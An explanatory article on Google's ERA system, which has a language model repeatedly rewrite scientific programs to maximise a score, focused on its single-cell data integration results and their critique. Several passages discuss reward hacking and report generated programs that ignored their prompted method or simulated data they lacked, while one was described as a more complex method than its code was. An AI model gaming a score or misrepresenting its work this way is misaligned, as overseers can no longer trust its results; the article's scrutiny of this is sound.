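# ERA's benchmark results in single-cell biology, neuroscience, satellite imaging, time series and numerical integration

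## What is ERA, and how does it search for better programs?

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system that writes scientific software automatically. The user supplies a problem, data and a way to score candidate programs. A large language model then rewrites a program repeatedly. ERA runs and scores each new version, and a search procedure picks which version the model rewrites next. After hundreds of rounds, ERA returns the highest-scoring program. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERA performed at the level of expert-written software in all six fields where it was tested.

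### Software written to a score

Much scientific software, unlike a payroll program, has no single correct output. For example, one member of the team studies deforestation with a program that reads satellite measurements and marks where forest has gone. No such program gets every patch of ground right, so a programmer can only measure how well it agrees with places where the answer is already known, and keep changing the code while the agreement improves. Aygün and colleagues call such programs *empirical software*, which they define as software "designed to maximize a definable or measurable quality score". In most cases the score measures how closely the program's output matches existing data.

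The team gives two reasons for building ERA: empirical software is used throughout science, and it is slow to write. For the first, Aygün and colleagues cite weather models, which approximate the physics of a column of air with adjustable formulas, and the chemistry Nobel Prizes of 1998, 2013 and 2024, for density functional theory, molecular simulation and protein structure prediction. Density functional theory is a weaker example, since it is primarily a physical theory rather than a program. For the second, they rely mostly on experience. A good program in a specialised field can take years to write, and its author usually chooses the design by intuition or convenience because coding every alternative would take too long. One referee, in the peer review file for *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026), objected that the paper gave no data or citations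 to show that the work is slow. The objection is fair, though few people who have written such code will doubt the claim.

A *scorable task* is a problem for which a computer can automatically run any candidate program and give it a numerical score. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, has many of them. In one, entrants get data on a set of machines and must give the probability that each machine fails, and a fixed formula compares those probabilities with what happened. "Find out why these machines fail" is not a scorable task as it stands, because there is no formula for grading the explanation. The same referee thought that both terms were "window dressing" for ordinary program search, but the terms are useful for specifying what a problem must have before ERA can work on it.

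Kaggle also publishes a *leaderboard* for each contest, a public ranking of methods by their scores on the same data under the same rules. Entrants can compare their methods with others without rerunning anyone else's code. Researchers keep leaderboards for scientific problems too, and several of the comparisons between ERA and human experts come from them.

The last term is *held-out data*, which the search never uses and which serves only to measure the finished program. For the numerical task, the team collected 38 integrals and split them at random, using 19 for the search and holding out the other 19. A program that only listed the answers to the 19 search integrals would get a perfect score in the search but be worthless on any other integral. Search scores can also overstate how good an ordinary program is, though by less. When a search tries a thousand programs and keeps the top scorer,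 part of that program's lead is likely to be luck on the particular examples, which does not carry over to new ones.

### The team, the papers and the tasks

Michael Brenner, of Harvard and Google Research, and Shibl Mourad, of Google DeepMind, co-led the project, according to Harvard SEAS's *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research*. Three Harvard doctoral students worked on it as student researchers at Google. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) credit the algorithm itself to work led by Eser Aygün, Gheorghe Comanici and Mourad.

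The team posted a preprint in September 2025 without naming the system, which they called "our method" or tree search. Dorfman and Brenner (2025) announced the preprint on 9 September in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance*, and added the name to that post the following April. The Nature paper came out on 19 May 2026. During peer review, referees complained that the first submission included the programs ERA had produced but not the search itself, so nobody could repeat the experiments or apply the method to a new problem. A reference version of the search is now public, and the Nature supplement has a table of running costs, which the referees had also found missing.

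The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models of 2025, to rewrite the programs. Aygün and colleagues found that the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved results only modestly. By the time of the Nature paper, they considered Gemini 3.1 Pro the state of the art, so the main results come from a model that was already well behind the best available.

ERA searched for programs to do five tasks besides forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. In the single-cell task, a program receives gene-activity readings from individual cells, taken in different laboratories or with different techniques, and must remove differences caused by measurement while keeping biological ones. In the neuroscience task, a program must use four time steps of activity from 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain to predict their activity up to 32 steps ahead. The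 satellite task is to assign one of 17 land-cover labels to each pixel of an overhead image. The time series task is to forecast future values for many different series of measurements from 28 datasets, with readings taken anywhere from seconds to years apart. The numerical task is to write a function that correctly evaluates integrals that a widely used Python function gets wrong.

The team picked these problems because progress on them had been slow and a better program would help at least one co-author's research. The problems are therefore not a random sample from science, and each one already had a score or could easily be given one.

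### One turn of the loop

Each search builds a tree of programs. Each *node* is a candidate program and its score, and branches connect each program to the model's revisions of it. The tree starts with a single node, the root. In the numerical integration task, the root was a plain call to the standard Python function that the team wanted to improve on, and in the time series task it was a short code template.

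To add a node, ERA first assembles a prompt, the text that the language model receives before it writes. The supplement to the Nature version of *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt for the machine-failure contest, which contains the contest's name, the metric, the format for the predictions, a few lines of each data file, and a request for complete code. In the single-cell task, the prompt also includes the code that loads the data and computes the metrics, so the model receives the exact grading procedure. ERA also adds the parent, which is the program to be revised, with its score and the logs from its run.

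The model then writes a new program in Python. It can change one constant, replace the learning algorithm or reorganise the whole program. Genetic programming, an older family of methods, also improves programs by mutation and selection, but it traditionally makes changes at random, and a random change to working code usually breaks it. ERA's language model can instead make a change that has some reason behind it, such as adding a standard textbook step for this kind of data.

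Next, ERA runs the new program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents faulty code from doing harm outside it. One run takes a minute and a half on average in the numerical task and more than three hours in the zebrafish task. If the program finishes and its output is valid, the scoring code gives it a number. Otherwise, it scores minus infinity. Failures are common. In the tree that Aygün and colleagues publish for one of the satellite searches, five of the first ten rewrites failed, and failures continued until the end of the search.

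ERA adds the new program to the tree, whatever its score, as a child of the program it came from. It then picks a node to revise, which may be the new one or any other, and repeats the cycle. When the budget runs out, ERA returns the highest-scoring program in the tree, which is often not the last one written.

Google Research's public code release, *ERA*, reduces the cycle to two functions that the user has to supply. One produces a new program from an old one, usually by prompting a language model. The other runs a program and scores it. The rest of the code handles bookkeeping and chooses which program to build on next.

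### How a research idea enters

The prompt can also include a *research idea*, a text that guides the whole search and is often the summary of a published method. In the Kaggle contests, which the team used to develop and tune the system, this text was general advice, such as to try several types of model, average their predictions and look for leaks in the data. In the single-cell task, it was a summary, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, of the paper behind a published method, so that every program in that search would be an attempt at the same method. Ideas can also come from a user, from language-model tools that search the literature, or from a comparison of two programs that earlier searches produced.

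During a search, ERA rewrites the code but keeps the research idea fixed. Another referee in the same peer review file could not tell from the first version of the paper whether a node stood for an idea, a piece of code or both. Aygün and colleagues now state that mutations occur in the code and that ideas are only part of the prompt. To explore several ideas, they run a separate search for each, with its own prompt, and compare the best programs afterwards, so the tree search itself never compares ideas. A person or another program has to list the ideas first, and a search that starts from a poor idea has no built-in way to replace it with a better one.

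The idea is an instruction in a prompt and nothing enforces it, so the code can depart from it over hundreds of rewrites. The search will favour a program that ignores the idea if that program scores higher. The team therefore had experts read the single-cell programs to check that they implemented the methods in their prompts, and nearly all of them did.

### Choosing which program to rewrite

The obvious policy would be to revise the best program so far, every time. It works until the model runs out of ways to improve that program, and then the search is stuck, even if a program in second place has a better design and only needs its details fixed. The opposite policy, to pick programs at random, wastes most of the effort on bad ones. ERA's rule is a compromise. It gives every node in the tree a selection value and revises the node whose value is highest:

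selection value = rank score + c × (1 / number of nodes) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this node)

The rank score measures how good the program is compared with the others in the tree. ERA sorts all the programs from worst to best, numbers them from 1 upward, and computes

rank score = (rank − 1) / (number of nodes − 1)

so that the worst program gets 0 and the best gets 1. (A tree with only one node would make the denominator zero, and there the rank score is simply 1.) The reason for using ranks is that the raw scores of different tasks have nothing in common. In the satellite task a score lies between 0 and 1. In the numerical task a perfect score is 0 and a bad program can get −80. After the conversion to ranks, one setting of the rule works for both, and a score of minus infinity is just another place at the bottom of the list. The price is that ranks throw away distances. A program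 that beats its nearest rival by a hair gains as much in rank as one that beats it by a mile.

The rest of the formula is a bonus for programs with few descendants. A program starts with one visit when it enters the tree and gains another whenever the search adds a descendant, so its visit count is one more than its number of descendants. Because the count is in the denominator, a program with many descendants gets almost no bonus, and a program that the model has never revised gets the largest one. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus. The team tuned it on the Kaggle contests and chose c = 1.

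Suppose a tree has three programs, and the model wrote the second by revising the first and the third by revising the second. The first has 3 visits, the second 2 and the third 1, for a total of 6. The second program has the best score and the first has the worst. With three nodes and c = 1, each node's bonus is √6 / 3, or about 0.82, divided by one more than its number of visits.

| Program | Visits | Rank score | Bonus | Selection value |
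|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The second program has the highest value, so the model rewrites it. The third has a larger bonus, but not large enough to make up for its lower rank.

Now suppose this line stops improving. The model rewrites the second program three times, and each new version scores lower than every program before it. The second program is still the best in the tree, so its rank score stays at 1, but its visits have risen from 2 to 5. The tree now has six nodes and 15 visits in total, and the second program's selection value has fallen to about 1.11. The third program still has only one visit, and the three failures below it have raised its rank score to 0.8, so its selection value is now about 1.12. The model therefore rewrites the third program next, although it has never been the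 best. If that rewrite works, it starts a new line. If it doesn't, the third program's visits also rise and the search moves elsewhere.

In a large tree the bonus is smaller and only affects the choice among good programs. In a search with 500 programs at an average depth of 20, counting the root as depth 1, the visits add up to 10,000, and a program that the model has never revised gets a bonus of 0.1. The best program gets almost no bonus if it has dozens of descendants, so an unrevised program can overtake it, but only if it ranks in about the top tenth. At that stage the search in effect works through the fifty or so best programs, revising each in turn when the leaders stop producing improvements.

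This search depends on keeping every program the model has written available until the end. Beam search keeps only a few promising candidates at each level of the tree and deletes the rest. A (1+λ) evolution strategy makes a batch of variants from one parent, selects one program to continue from, and discards the earlier history. Both methods save memory and effort, but they can't return to a candidate they discarded earlier. Aygün and colleagues drew this contrast after a referee found their description of the search too vague to tell which family of methods it belonged to.

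The formula comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself to play board games, but ERA applies it differently. AlphaZero starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing among a limited set of legal moves at each level. A program has no such list of moves, because the model can always write another revision of it. ERA therefore compares all the nodes in the tree at once instead of descending from the root. This is why the published code is called Flat UCB Tree Search ("UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, the general name for rules that add a bonus for uncertainty). Traditional tree searches for games also estimate how promising a position is by playing random games from it to the end. ERA doesn't need to do this, because it can run each program and get its score directly.

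The methods section refers to computing mean values over the tree, as AlphaZero does, but the algorithm printed beside it ranks each program by its own score alone, without averaging. The worked example above follows the printed algorithm.

### Plateaus and jumps

In an ERA search, the best score tends to stay nearly flat for long stretches, then jump when one rewrite contains something that works. Aygün and colleagues report that the score levels off after 300 to 1,000 nodes, and several of their budgets fall in that range: 300 nodes for each dataset in the first round of time series searches, 500 for each single-cell search, and 1,000 for the integrals. The COVID-19 searches ran longer, to 2,000 nodes each.

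The satellite search that had five failures in its first ten rewrites followed the usual pattern, making most of its gain in the first eighth of the run. Its score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 1 would be perfect. The best program had reached 0.63 by node 15, 0.76 by node 49 and 0.79 by node 130. The remaining 870 or so programs raised the best score to 0.815. The early gains came from changes that a specialist would recognise, such as a stronger image-recognition network or averaging the predictions for several flipped copies of the same image.

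Aygün and colleagues show that the search on the integrals, by contrast, reached a score of about −2.09 at node 411, where 0 is perfect, and then stayed within 0.02 of that score for more than 270 programs. At node 687 the score jumped to −0.88, and it ended at −0.85 after a little over 1,000 nodes. A budget of 600 nodes would have missed that jump, the largest improvement in the second half of the run, so a flat curve is weak evidence that a search has found the best program it can reach.

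## How did ERA improve on published methods for combining single-cell data?

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, and the technique counts these copies in each cell. The counts form a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Most counts are zero, partly because the technique misses much of the RNA. Biologists use these tables to work out what types of cell a tissue contains and how the cells change with age or disease.

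One study rarely covers enough people or tissues, so researchers pool data from many studies. But the counts also depend on the measurement process. The same tissue can produce different counts in laboratories with different equipment, or in one laboratory on different days. Cells measured together form a *batch*, and differences caused by the measurement process are *batch effects*. If a researcher pools batches from two laboratories and has a computer group similar cells, the cells may be grouped by laboratory instead of by cell type.

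ERA's single-cell task, known as batch integration, is to bring together cells of the same type from different batches while keeping different types apart. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, since shuffling the cells at random mixes the batches perfectly but destroys the biological information, and leaving the data unchanged preserves that information but also every batch effect. Aygün and colleagues count nearly 300 tools for this task. Researchers still don't agree on the best one, according to *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a commentary on ERA by a University of Virginia researcher who builds bioinformatics tools.

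### How the benchmark scores a method

Open Problems is a community project that maintains public benchmarks for single-cell analysis. The ERA team used version 2.0.0 of the project's batch integration benchmark, with results from a run in January 2025. Open Problems' *Batch integration* describes the six datasets, which together hold about 1.75 million cells.

| Dataset | Contents | Differences between samples |
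|---|---|---|
| Diabetic Kidney Disease | Human kidney | Donors with and without the disease |
| GTEx v9 | Eight human tissues | 16 donors, four sequencing methods |
| HypoMap | Mouse hypothalamus | Cells from a combined reference atlas |
| Immune Cell Atlas | Immune cells from 16 human tissues | 12 donors |
| Mouse Pancreatic Islet Atlas | Mouse pancreas | Sex, age, chemical stress, diabetes and its treatment |
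| Tabula Sapiens | 24 human organs | 15 donors |

The benchmark applies 13 metrics to each dataset. Five measure how well the batches mix. One of these, iLISI, estimates how many batches are represented among each cell's nearest neighbours. The other eight measure how much biological variation remains. For example, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares groups of similar cells with the cell-type labels that came with the data. Six of the eight depend on such labels.

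A raw value of 0.6 may be excellent on one metric and poor on another. Open Problems therefore also runs seven control methods whose quality is obvious in advance. Some are bad on purpose, such as the random shuffle, and some cheat, such as one that places every cell according to its label. For each metric on each dataset, the lowest control sets the zero point and the highest control sets the top of the scale:

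scaled score = (raw score − lowest control) / (highest control − lowest control)

If the controls run from 0.2 to 0.9, a method with a raw score of 0.6 gets (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.57. A method that does worse than every control gets 0, and one that does better than every control gets 1.

The overall score is the plain average of 78 measurements (13 metrics on each of six datasets). A method gets 0 for any measurement it fails to produce, the same as the worst control. This rule strongly affects the rankings, because a method that runs out of memory on one dataset loses a sixth of the possible score, and one whose output is the wrong kind for a metric loses a thirteenth.

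### The search data and the competitors

ERA did not use the six benchmark datasets during its search. Aygün and colleagues instead looked for a similar dataset in CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell data that also includes the benchmark datasets. They required at least 2,000 healthy human cells, with at least ten cell types, seven donors and two sequencing techniques that also occur in the benchmark. This left 22 candidates, and they chose one by hand.

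The team drew two separate random samples of 20,000 cells from it. ERA used the first to score programs during the search, which had a budget of 500 nodes and took about seven hours. The team ran three searches for each method and took the best program from each. They used the second sample to choose among those three, and only the chosen program's score on the benchmark datasets counted as the result for that method.

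This design is sound. The two samples come from the same dataset, so the second is a weak test of whether a program works on other data. The benchmark is a much stronger test because it has about 87 times as many cells as the search sample and includes mouse tissue and diseased donors, whereas the search used only healthy people.

The leaderboard listed 19 methods, but three appeared twice, once in each of two programming languages, which left 16 distinct methods. The team excluded six foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on huge collections of cells, because they had much more training data and did very badly anyway. Only one of the six beat the control that does no integration. The team also excluded scANVI, which has an advantage because it trains on the cell-type labels that most of the metrics use to check the result. Aygün and colleagues counted it as an eighth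 control.

Excluding scANVI from the comparison could have given ERA an advantage, but it was the right decision because the comparison was among methods that work without labels. A researcher who already has reliable labels might still prefer scANVI. The foundation models were also excluded, but this did not help ERA because none of them ranked near the top.

The team gave ERA a research idea from each of the nine remaining methods, and a tenth from the paper on TabVI, a neural-network method with no public code. They also ran an eleventh set of searches with no advice. These are the 11 *base methods*. The team ran three searches for each, 33 in total, which produced about 16,500 programs.

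### The winning program

ERA's version beat the published one for eight of the nine methods. The searches without advice also produced a program that outscored everything on the leaderboard, and it worked much like ComBat, the best published method. The top program scored 14% higher than ComBat and came from the searches that started from BBKNN, a method from 2019. After further searches with other ideas, 40 of ERA's programs outscored every published method.

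ComBat dates from 2007, when biologists measured gene activity with microarrays, an older technology. For each gene, it estimates how far a batch's values are shifted and stretched compared with the other batches. Estimates for single genes can be erratic, so ComBat pulls each one towards the typical estimate for the batch before reversing the shift and stretch. The correction is global, meaning every cell in a batch gets the same adjustment for a given gene.

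BBKNN (batch balanced k-nearest neighbours) adjusts the graph of similar cells and leaves the gene values unchanged. Many single-cell analyses build this graph by linking each cell to its nearest neighbours, then look for groups in it. If batch effects are strong, nearly all of a cell's neighbours come from its own batch. BBKNN instead looks for neighbours in each batch separately. With three batches and three neighbours from each, every cell gets nine links, six of them to other batches.

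ERA's winning program does both, in the following order:

1. It rescales each cell's counts to a total of 10,000 and takes logarithms, so that cells with more captured RNA do not look different for that reason alone.
2. It rescales each gene to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops a few very active genes from dominating.
3. It applies ComBat to remove the shift and stretch of each batch.
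4. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress thousands of genes into a much smaller set of coordinates. A set of coordinates like this is an *embedding*.
5. It finds each cell's nearest neighbours within every batch separately, using that embedding.
6. It merges the neighbour lists into one graph.

The published BBKNN method also uses PCA, but on uncorrected data. The two corrections complement each other because ComBat removes differences that affect a whole batch in the same way, while the balanced neighbour search handles differences that affect only some cell types.

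The prompt for this search contained a summary of BBKNN and no instruction to combine it with anything. The language model added ComBat on attempt 429 of 500. ComBat was a natural choice because a widely used Python package for single-cell analysis runs it with a single command. The other two BBKNN searches did not find the combination. One corrected the data in another way, and the other changed how the links between batches work and grouped the cells on the graph. A team that ran only one search would probably have missed the best program.

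### Where the gain comes from

To find out which steps mattered, Aygün and colleagues removed each one in turn and scored the remaining method on the benchmark, running each variant three times. They also replaced ERA's neighbour search with the one in the published BBKNN package. The ComBat step was critical with either neighbour search. So the valuable part is the idea of running ComBat before BBKNN, and a biologist can probably get most of the benefit from two existing packages without ERA's code.

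ERA's versions might also have scored higher because the leaderboard did not use the best settings, or hyperparameters, for the published methods. To test this, the team tuned the published methods on the search data with Optuna, a program that looks for good settings automatically, and found that ERA's versions were still better. However, Optuna got only five trials for each setting, so a method with six settings got 30 trials, while ERA wrote 1,500 programs for each method. The comparison makes it unlikely that a little tuning would close the gap, but thorough tuning might.

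ERA also won one of those comparisons by default. Aygün and colleagues report that the tuned version of mnnCorrect ran out of memory on all six benchmark datasets. Running out of memory is a real defect in a tool, but it doesn't show that ERA's version integrates data better when both run.

The same problem affects the comparison with published BBKNN. BBKNN returns a graph and no embedding, but several metrics need an embedding or corrected gene values. On the current version of the leaderboard, Mueller, Luecken and colleagues' *Batch Integration* plots BBKNN on only six of the 13 metrics that the ERA team used. BBKNN gets 0 on the other seven, so even perfect scores on those six would give it at most 6/13, or about 0.46.

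Aygün and colleagues report that ERA's program equalled or beat published BBKNN on 11 of the 13 metrics. If the January 2025 run had the same seven gaps, as the method's output implies, seven of those 11 results were automatic, because a missing score counts as 0 and no score can be lower. On the six metrics where both programs had a real score, ERA's equalled or beat the original on four. Most of the difference between the two overall scores therefore probably comes from metrics on which the original had no score. The team also plotted a comparison limited to measurements that the published method and all three of ERA's replicates completed, but for BBKNN this covers at most 30 of the 78 measurements.

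ComBat is a better comparison because it returns corrected gene values, from which the benchmark can derive an embedding and a graph. Mueller and colleagues plot its scores on all 13 metrics, so missing ComBat scores don't explain ERA's 14% lead over it.

However, ComBat ranks high partly because it has a score on every metric. In the current results it trails most other methods on ARI, and only one method does worse on iLISI. It does better on a metric of whether the most variable genes stay the same after correction. Harmony and scVI, two widely used methods, have no score on that metric because they don't return corrected gene values. A full score on one metric adds 0.077 to the overall average. If ComBat's overall score were 0.5, ERA's 14% lead would be slightly less than that, at 0.07. ComBat is the best published method under this particular way of averaging, but a different treatment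 of missing scores could have put another method at the top.

### Repeat searches and the expert check

ERA's own programs also failed on parts of the benchmark. Of the 78 measurements, the weakest of the three BBKNN replicates completed only 30, the weakest TabVI replicate 45, and the weakest replicate of Scanorama, another of the nine published methods, 57. Aygün and colleagues explain that every program ran on just 20,000 cells during the searches, so the searches did not select against programs that need too much memory or time.

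The difference in size matters because a program that stores the distance between every pair of cells needs 400 million numbers for 20,000 cells, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory, but about 148 billion for the roughly 385,000 cells in HypoMap, or more than a terabyte. A scorer that ran each candidate once on a large dataset, or penalised memory use, would have caught such programs early.

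In their February 2026 reply to the referees, in the *Peer Review File*, the team said the variation between repeated runs was around 5%. That figure can hardly include the incomplete replicates, because a program with 30 of 78 measurements cannot score above 0.38, even if all 30 are perfect. Using the second sample of cells, the team chose a BBKNN program that did run at full size. But that sample had only 20,000 cells, so it could not have shown them which programs would fail at full size.

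The experts who compared the code with the prompts judged that 28 of the 30 programs for which a method was requested implemented it. One exception was supposed to implement LIGER, which breaks the data down into shared and batch-specific patterns, but it used ComBat and a compression step instead. The other was supposed to implement Scanorama but called an existing tool for a related method.

The experts accepted quite large additions to a published method. They marked the winning program as both following BBKNN and innovative, although its most important step comes from a different method. This is reasonable if the question is whether the code contains BBKNN, but it means that ERA's version of BBKNN and the original it beat are not two implementations of the same algorithm.

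ERA used ComBat in four programs without being prompted to: the BBKNN winner, the LIGER exception and two of the three searches without advice. The third search without advice used a simpler form of the same idea, rescaling each gene within each batch. ERA repeatedly used plain linear corrections, which suggests that they score well on the 13 metrics.

### Do the metrics measure good integration?

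The most serious objections to this result concern the benchmark. Referee 9, who focused on the single-cell task in the *Peer Review File*, accepted that ERA had improved the score as directed but questioned the value of the score.

The first objection is that the cell-type labels are not a clear ground truth. Researchers usually group the cells with software, then name each group by the genes active in it. A method's score on a metric such as ARI therefore depends partly on how closely it agrees with the software that produced the labels.

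The dataset descriptions support this. Open Problems notes that the creators of the Immune Cell Atlas annotated its cells using a machine-learning tool they had developed, combined with detailed manual curation. The GTEx researchers used a neural network to integrate their data across donors, tissues and laboratory methods. The labels are still informative, because immune cells and muscle cells do differ and experts checked many of the assignments. They are less reliable for closely related cell types, where a better integration method would be most useful.

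The second objection is that integration may remove real biological differences. If each patient is a batch, any difference between patients counts as a batch effect, including differences in genes, age and disease. The referee would prefer a test in which one sample is sequenced side by side on different platforms, because any difference must then come from the measurement.

ERA's search data had this problem because the team treated each donor as a batch. A program could raise its mixing scores by making donors look alike, whether or not their differences were technical. The biology metrics would penalize it for blurring labelled cell types, but not for removing differences within a type.

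ComBat can mistake a difference in cell types for a batch effect. Suppose one gene has a value of 5 in T cells and 1 in B cells, with no batch effect at all. Donor A's sample is 80% T cells, so the gene's average is 4.2. Donor B's is 20% T cells, so the average is 1.8. Without information about cell types, ComBat treats the difference as a batch effect and moves both averages to about 3. The T cells, which had identical values before, now have a value of 3.8 in donor A and 6.2 in donor B. Real data has thousands of genes and the errors partly cancel, but the risk is greatest when donors differ in which cells they have, and disease researchers are often looking for exactly those differences.

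This objection applies most strongly to the benchmark's kidney and pancreas datasets. The kidney study found more injured cells of one type in donors with diabetes. The metrics penalize a method for blending those cells with healthy ones only if the injured cells have their own label. GTEx comes closer to the test the referee wants because its researchers applied four sequencing methods to each of 25 samples. ERA's winner did at least as well as published BBKNN on every dataset, including GTEx, but BBKNN's missing scores weaken that comparison.

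Referee 9 also called the gains modest for the best program and minimal for most of the others, and would have been more impressed by a completely new approach than by a recombination of known ones. That description is accurate, but it doesn't clearly count against ERA. ComBat and BBKNN are well known and easy to run, and the combination beat every method on a public leaderboard in a field with hundreds of tools. Finding useful combinations that people have overlooked is a reasonable job for an automated search, even if it takes little originality.

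The team did not answer Referee 9 in either of its two replies, from February and April 2026. Some of the specialist reviewers' reports had not arrived by the February reply, and the April reply was to other referees. The team came closest to an answer when a different referee asked about reward hacking, which means raising a score without serving its purpose. It said that people must read the code, and that it had kept the benchmark data well away from the search.

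Both precautions are good, but neither can show that the metrics are right, because the search and the final test on held-out data used the same 13. Using the same metrics also gave ERA an advantage over the published methods, whose developers were not trying to maximise the average of those metrics. The tuning experiment partly offset this advantage.

The gain could still be useful in practice. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* judges the single-cell improvements "real and meaningful", and notes that the best programs are easy to understand because they are mostly hybrids of known algorithms. It also warns that programs with a high rank do not always do as well on the messier data of actual studies. A direct test would be to run ERA's program on a dataset with a known biological difference between patients, such as the injured kidney cells, and check whether the difference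 remains.

### The leaderboard since then

The benchmark has changed since the ERA team used it. In July 2026, Open Problems' *Benchmarks* listed batch integration with 18 methods and 13 metrics. By August, Mueller and colleagues had posted a release candidate, a version still under test, with 24 methods and 17 metrics on the same six datasets. Two of the four new metrics check that groups of similar cells do not match the batches. The other two are variants of an existing test of mixing.

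This version contains only 1,862 of an expected 3,162 results, and its automatic checks flag 57 serious errors. BBKNN has 47 of its 102 expected results, mnnCorrect completed one of six datasets, and one of the new metrics has no results for any method.

None of the methods plotted on the page is identified as ERA's. The team calculated its programs' scores itself, using the benchmark's published data and scaling rules, and compared them with the January 2025 results, so the 14% lead is relative to those results. To find out whether the program still beats every published method, someone would have to score it on all 17 metrics alongside the newer entries. One of these, Density-Adaptive BBSG, has the highest iLISI score of any method on the page.

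## Where did the forty winning single-cell methods come from?

The BBKNN program is the best of 40 ERA programs that outscored every published method on the leaderboard. Aygün and colleagues found these 40 among 87 methods from four sources. Eleven are the base methods. Another 55 are recombinations, made by prompting ERA to merge the strengths of two methods from earlier searches. The other 21 began as suggestions from two of Google's AI research tools. Gemini Deep Research searches the web and writes a report, while AI co-scientist uses several language-model agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

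| Source | Methods | Winners | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base methods | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Recombinations | 55 | 29 | 53% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| All | 87 | 40 | 46% |

Recombinations supplied 29 of the 40 winners, but mostly because Aygün and colleagues tried so many of them. Recombinations succeeded at almost the same rate as the base methods, even though they seem to have had one search each, while each base method got three and the team kept the best program of the three. The evidence for one search per recombination is a comparison the team made between the code of every pair of programs. It covered 5,886 pairs, which is what 109 programs would give, with 33 from the base methods and one from each of the other 76 methods.

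Only AI co-scientist's low rate clearly stands out. Twelve methods drawn at random from the recombinations and co-scientist ideas together would include so few winners only about once in 200 draws. Chance could much more easily explain the gap between the two AI tools, producing one that large about once in 12 draws. With only nine Deep Research ideas, one more winner would raise that tool's rate by 11 percentage points. Even the 55 recombinations are a smaller sample than they look, because each base method is a parent of ten of them and one strong parent can produce several winners.

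### How a recombination works

Eleven methods make 55 pairs (11 × 10 / 2), and the team ran a recombination for every pair:

1. It took the code of one program from each of the two methods.
2. It gave both programs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a request to explain the main principles that differ between them.
3. It put the explanation into a new prompt, with an instruction in capital letters to combine the best parts of both. The hybrid had to be "TRULY WONDERFUL" and score higher than either.
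4. It ran a new search of 500 nodes with that prompt.

The new search receives a description of the parent programs in words, and the model writes the hybrid from scratch. Traditional genetic programming swaps fragments of code between two programs, which often breaks both. A description avoids that problem but loses any detail the model leaves out. The request in step 2 also doesn't call for working out which parts of each program produced its score, so the model's choice of the best parts is a guess that the search then tests.

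Two referees in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that this resembles earlier work. The closest precedent is RHEA, which turns each expert's solution into a common kind of model and then evolves those models. The team added the reference and said that ERA's advantage is that it combines the ideas directly through prompts.

### Did the hybrids beat their parents?

The overall benchmark score is a poor way to compare a hybrid with its parents, because a program gets 0 for every measurement it fails to complete. Suppose a parent scores 0.70 on every measurement it completes but runs out of memory on one of the six datasets. It gets 0 on 13 of the 78 measurements, and its overall score drops to 0.58. A hybrid that scores 0.65 on all 78 would have a higher overall score, despite doing worse on every measurement that both completed.

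Aygün and colleagues therefore averaged only the measurements that all three programs completed. On that basis, 24 of the 55 recombinations beat both parents, another 22 beat only one, and nine beat neither.

If a hybrid were on average just as good as its parents, it would come first in about a third of the comparisons, or 18, and last in another 18. Hybrids actually came first in 24 and last in nine. This is some evidence that merging two methods improves on both, and stronger evidence that it seldom produces a method worse than both.

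Comparing only shared measurements is a fair way to test the ideas, but it hides failures that would matter to a user. If a hybrid crashes on the largest dataset, that dataset drops out of the comparison. The number of shared measurements also differs between trios. These results therefore can't be combined with the count of 40, which uses the full score with zeros for missing measurements. A hybrid can beat both of its parents and still lose to ComBat, the best published method, or beat ComBat without beating both parents.

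Seven of the hybrids, five base methods and two co-scientist ideas had full scores below that of a control that does no integration, so the team's chart of all the methods omits them. Missing measurements probably explain some of these low scores. None of the 55 hybrids beat the BBKNN program, which is itself an unplanned recombination.

### Ideas from AI research tools

The prompt asked Gemini Deep Research for ten "highly novel and creative ideas" for a "SUPERHUMAN METHOD", named 12 of the 13 metrics, and set the aim of maximising their average. It also banned the use of cell-type labels and warned that a dataset could have 329,762 cells, so a method must not run out of memory. The team dropped one idea by hand, leaving nine. They then used a second prompt to rewrite each idea as a description, a list of steps and some notes, so that it resembled the summaries of published methods.

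These ideas therefore started with an advantage over the published methods. Still, a 44% success rate is respectable for ideas that no human expert had tried first. It suggests that ERA doesn't need to start from a proven method, although nine ideas from one prompt are a small sample of what the tool can produce.

It is harder to say why co-scientist did so much worse, but its ideas may have been too elaborate for the model to implement. Aygün and colleagues publish an expert check of the single-cell code only for the base methods, but their check for the COVID-19 task fits this explanation. The experts judged that three of the four co-scientist programs followed their ideas only partially and the fourth did not follow its idea at all. In several of them, the model had replaced complex components with LightGBM, a standard machine-learning library. All ten Deep Research programs followed their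 ideas, though some did so by simulating outside data they did not have.

Only one of the four co-scientist programs beat the official COVID-19 forecast, and it was the one that departed from the idea in its prompt. Aygün and colleagues describe it as a "far more complex" graph neural network that models the interactions between states, but according to the experts' notes, the code is an ordinary regression built with LightGBM. A winning score isn't necessarily evidence for the idea in the prompt, so someone has to read the code before crediting the tool that suggested the idea. The same applies to the five single-cell winners that began as AI suggestions.

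### How novel are the forty?

The abstract says ERA discovered "40 novel methods", which overstates their novelty. Six of the 40 are base methods, which came from searches whose prompts either described an existing method or gave no advice. Experts read the 33 base programs and marked only one, the BBKNN winner, as innovative.

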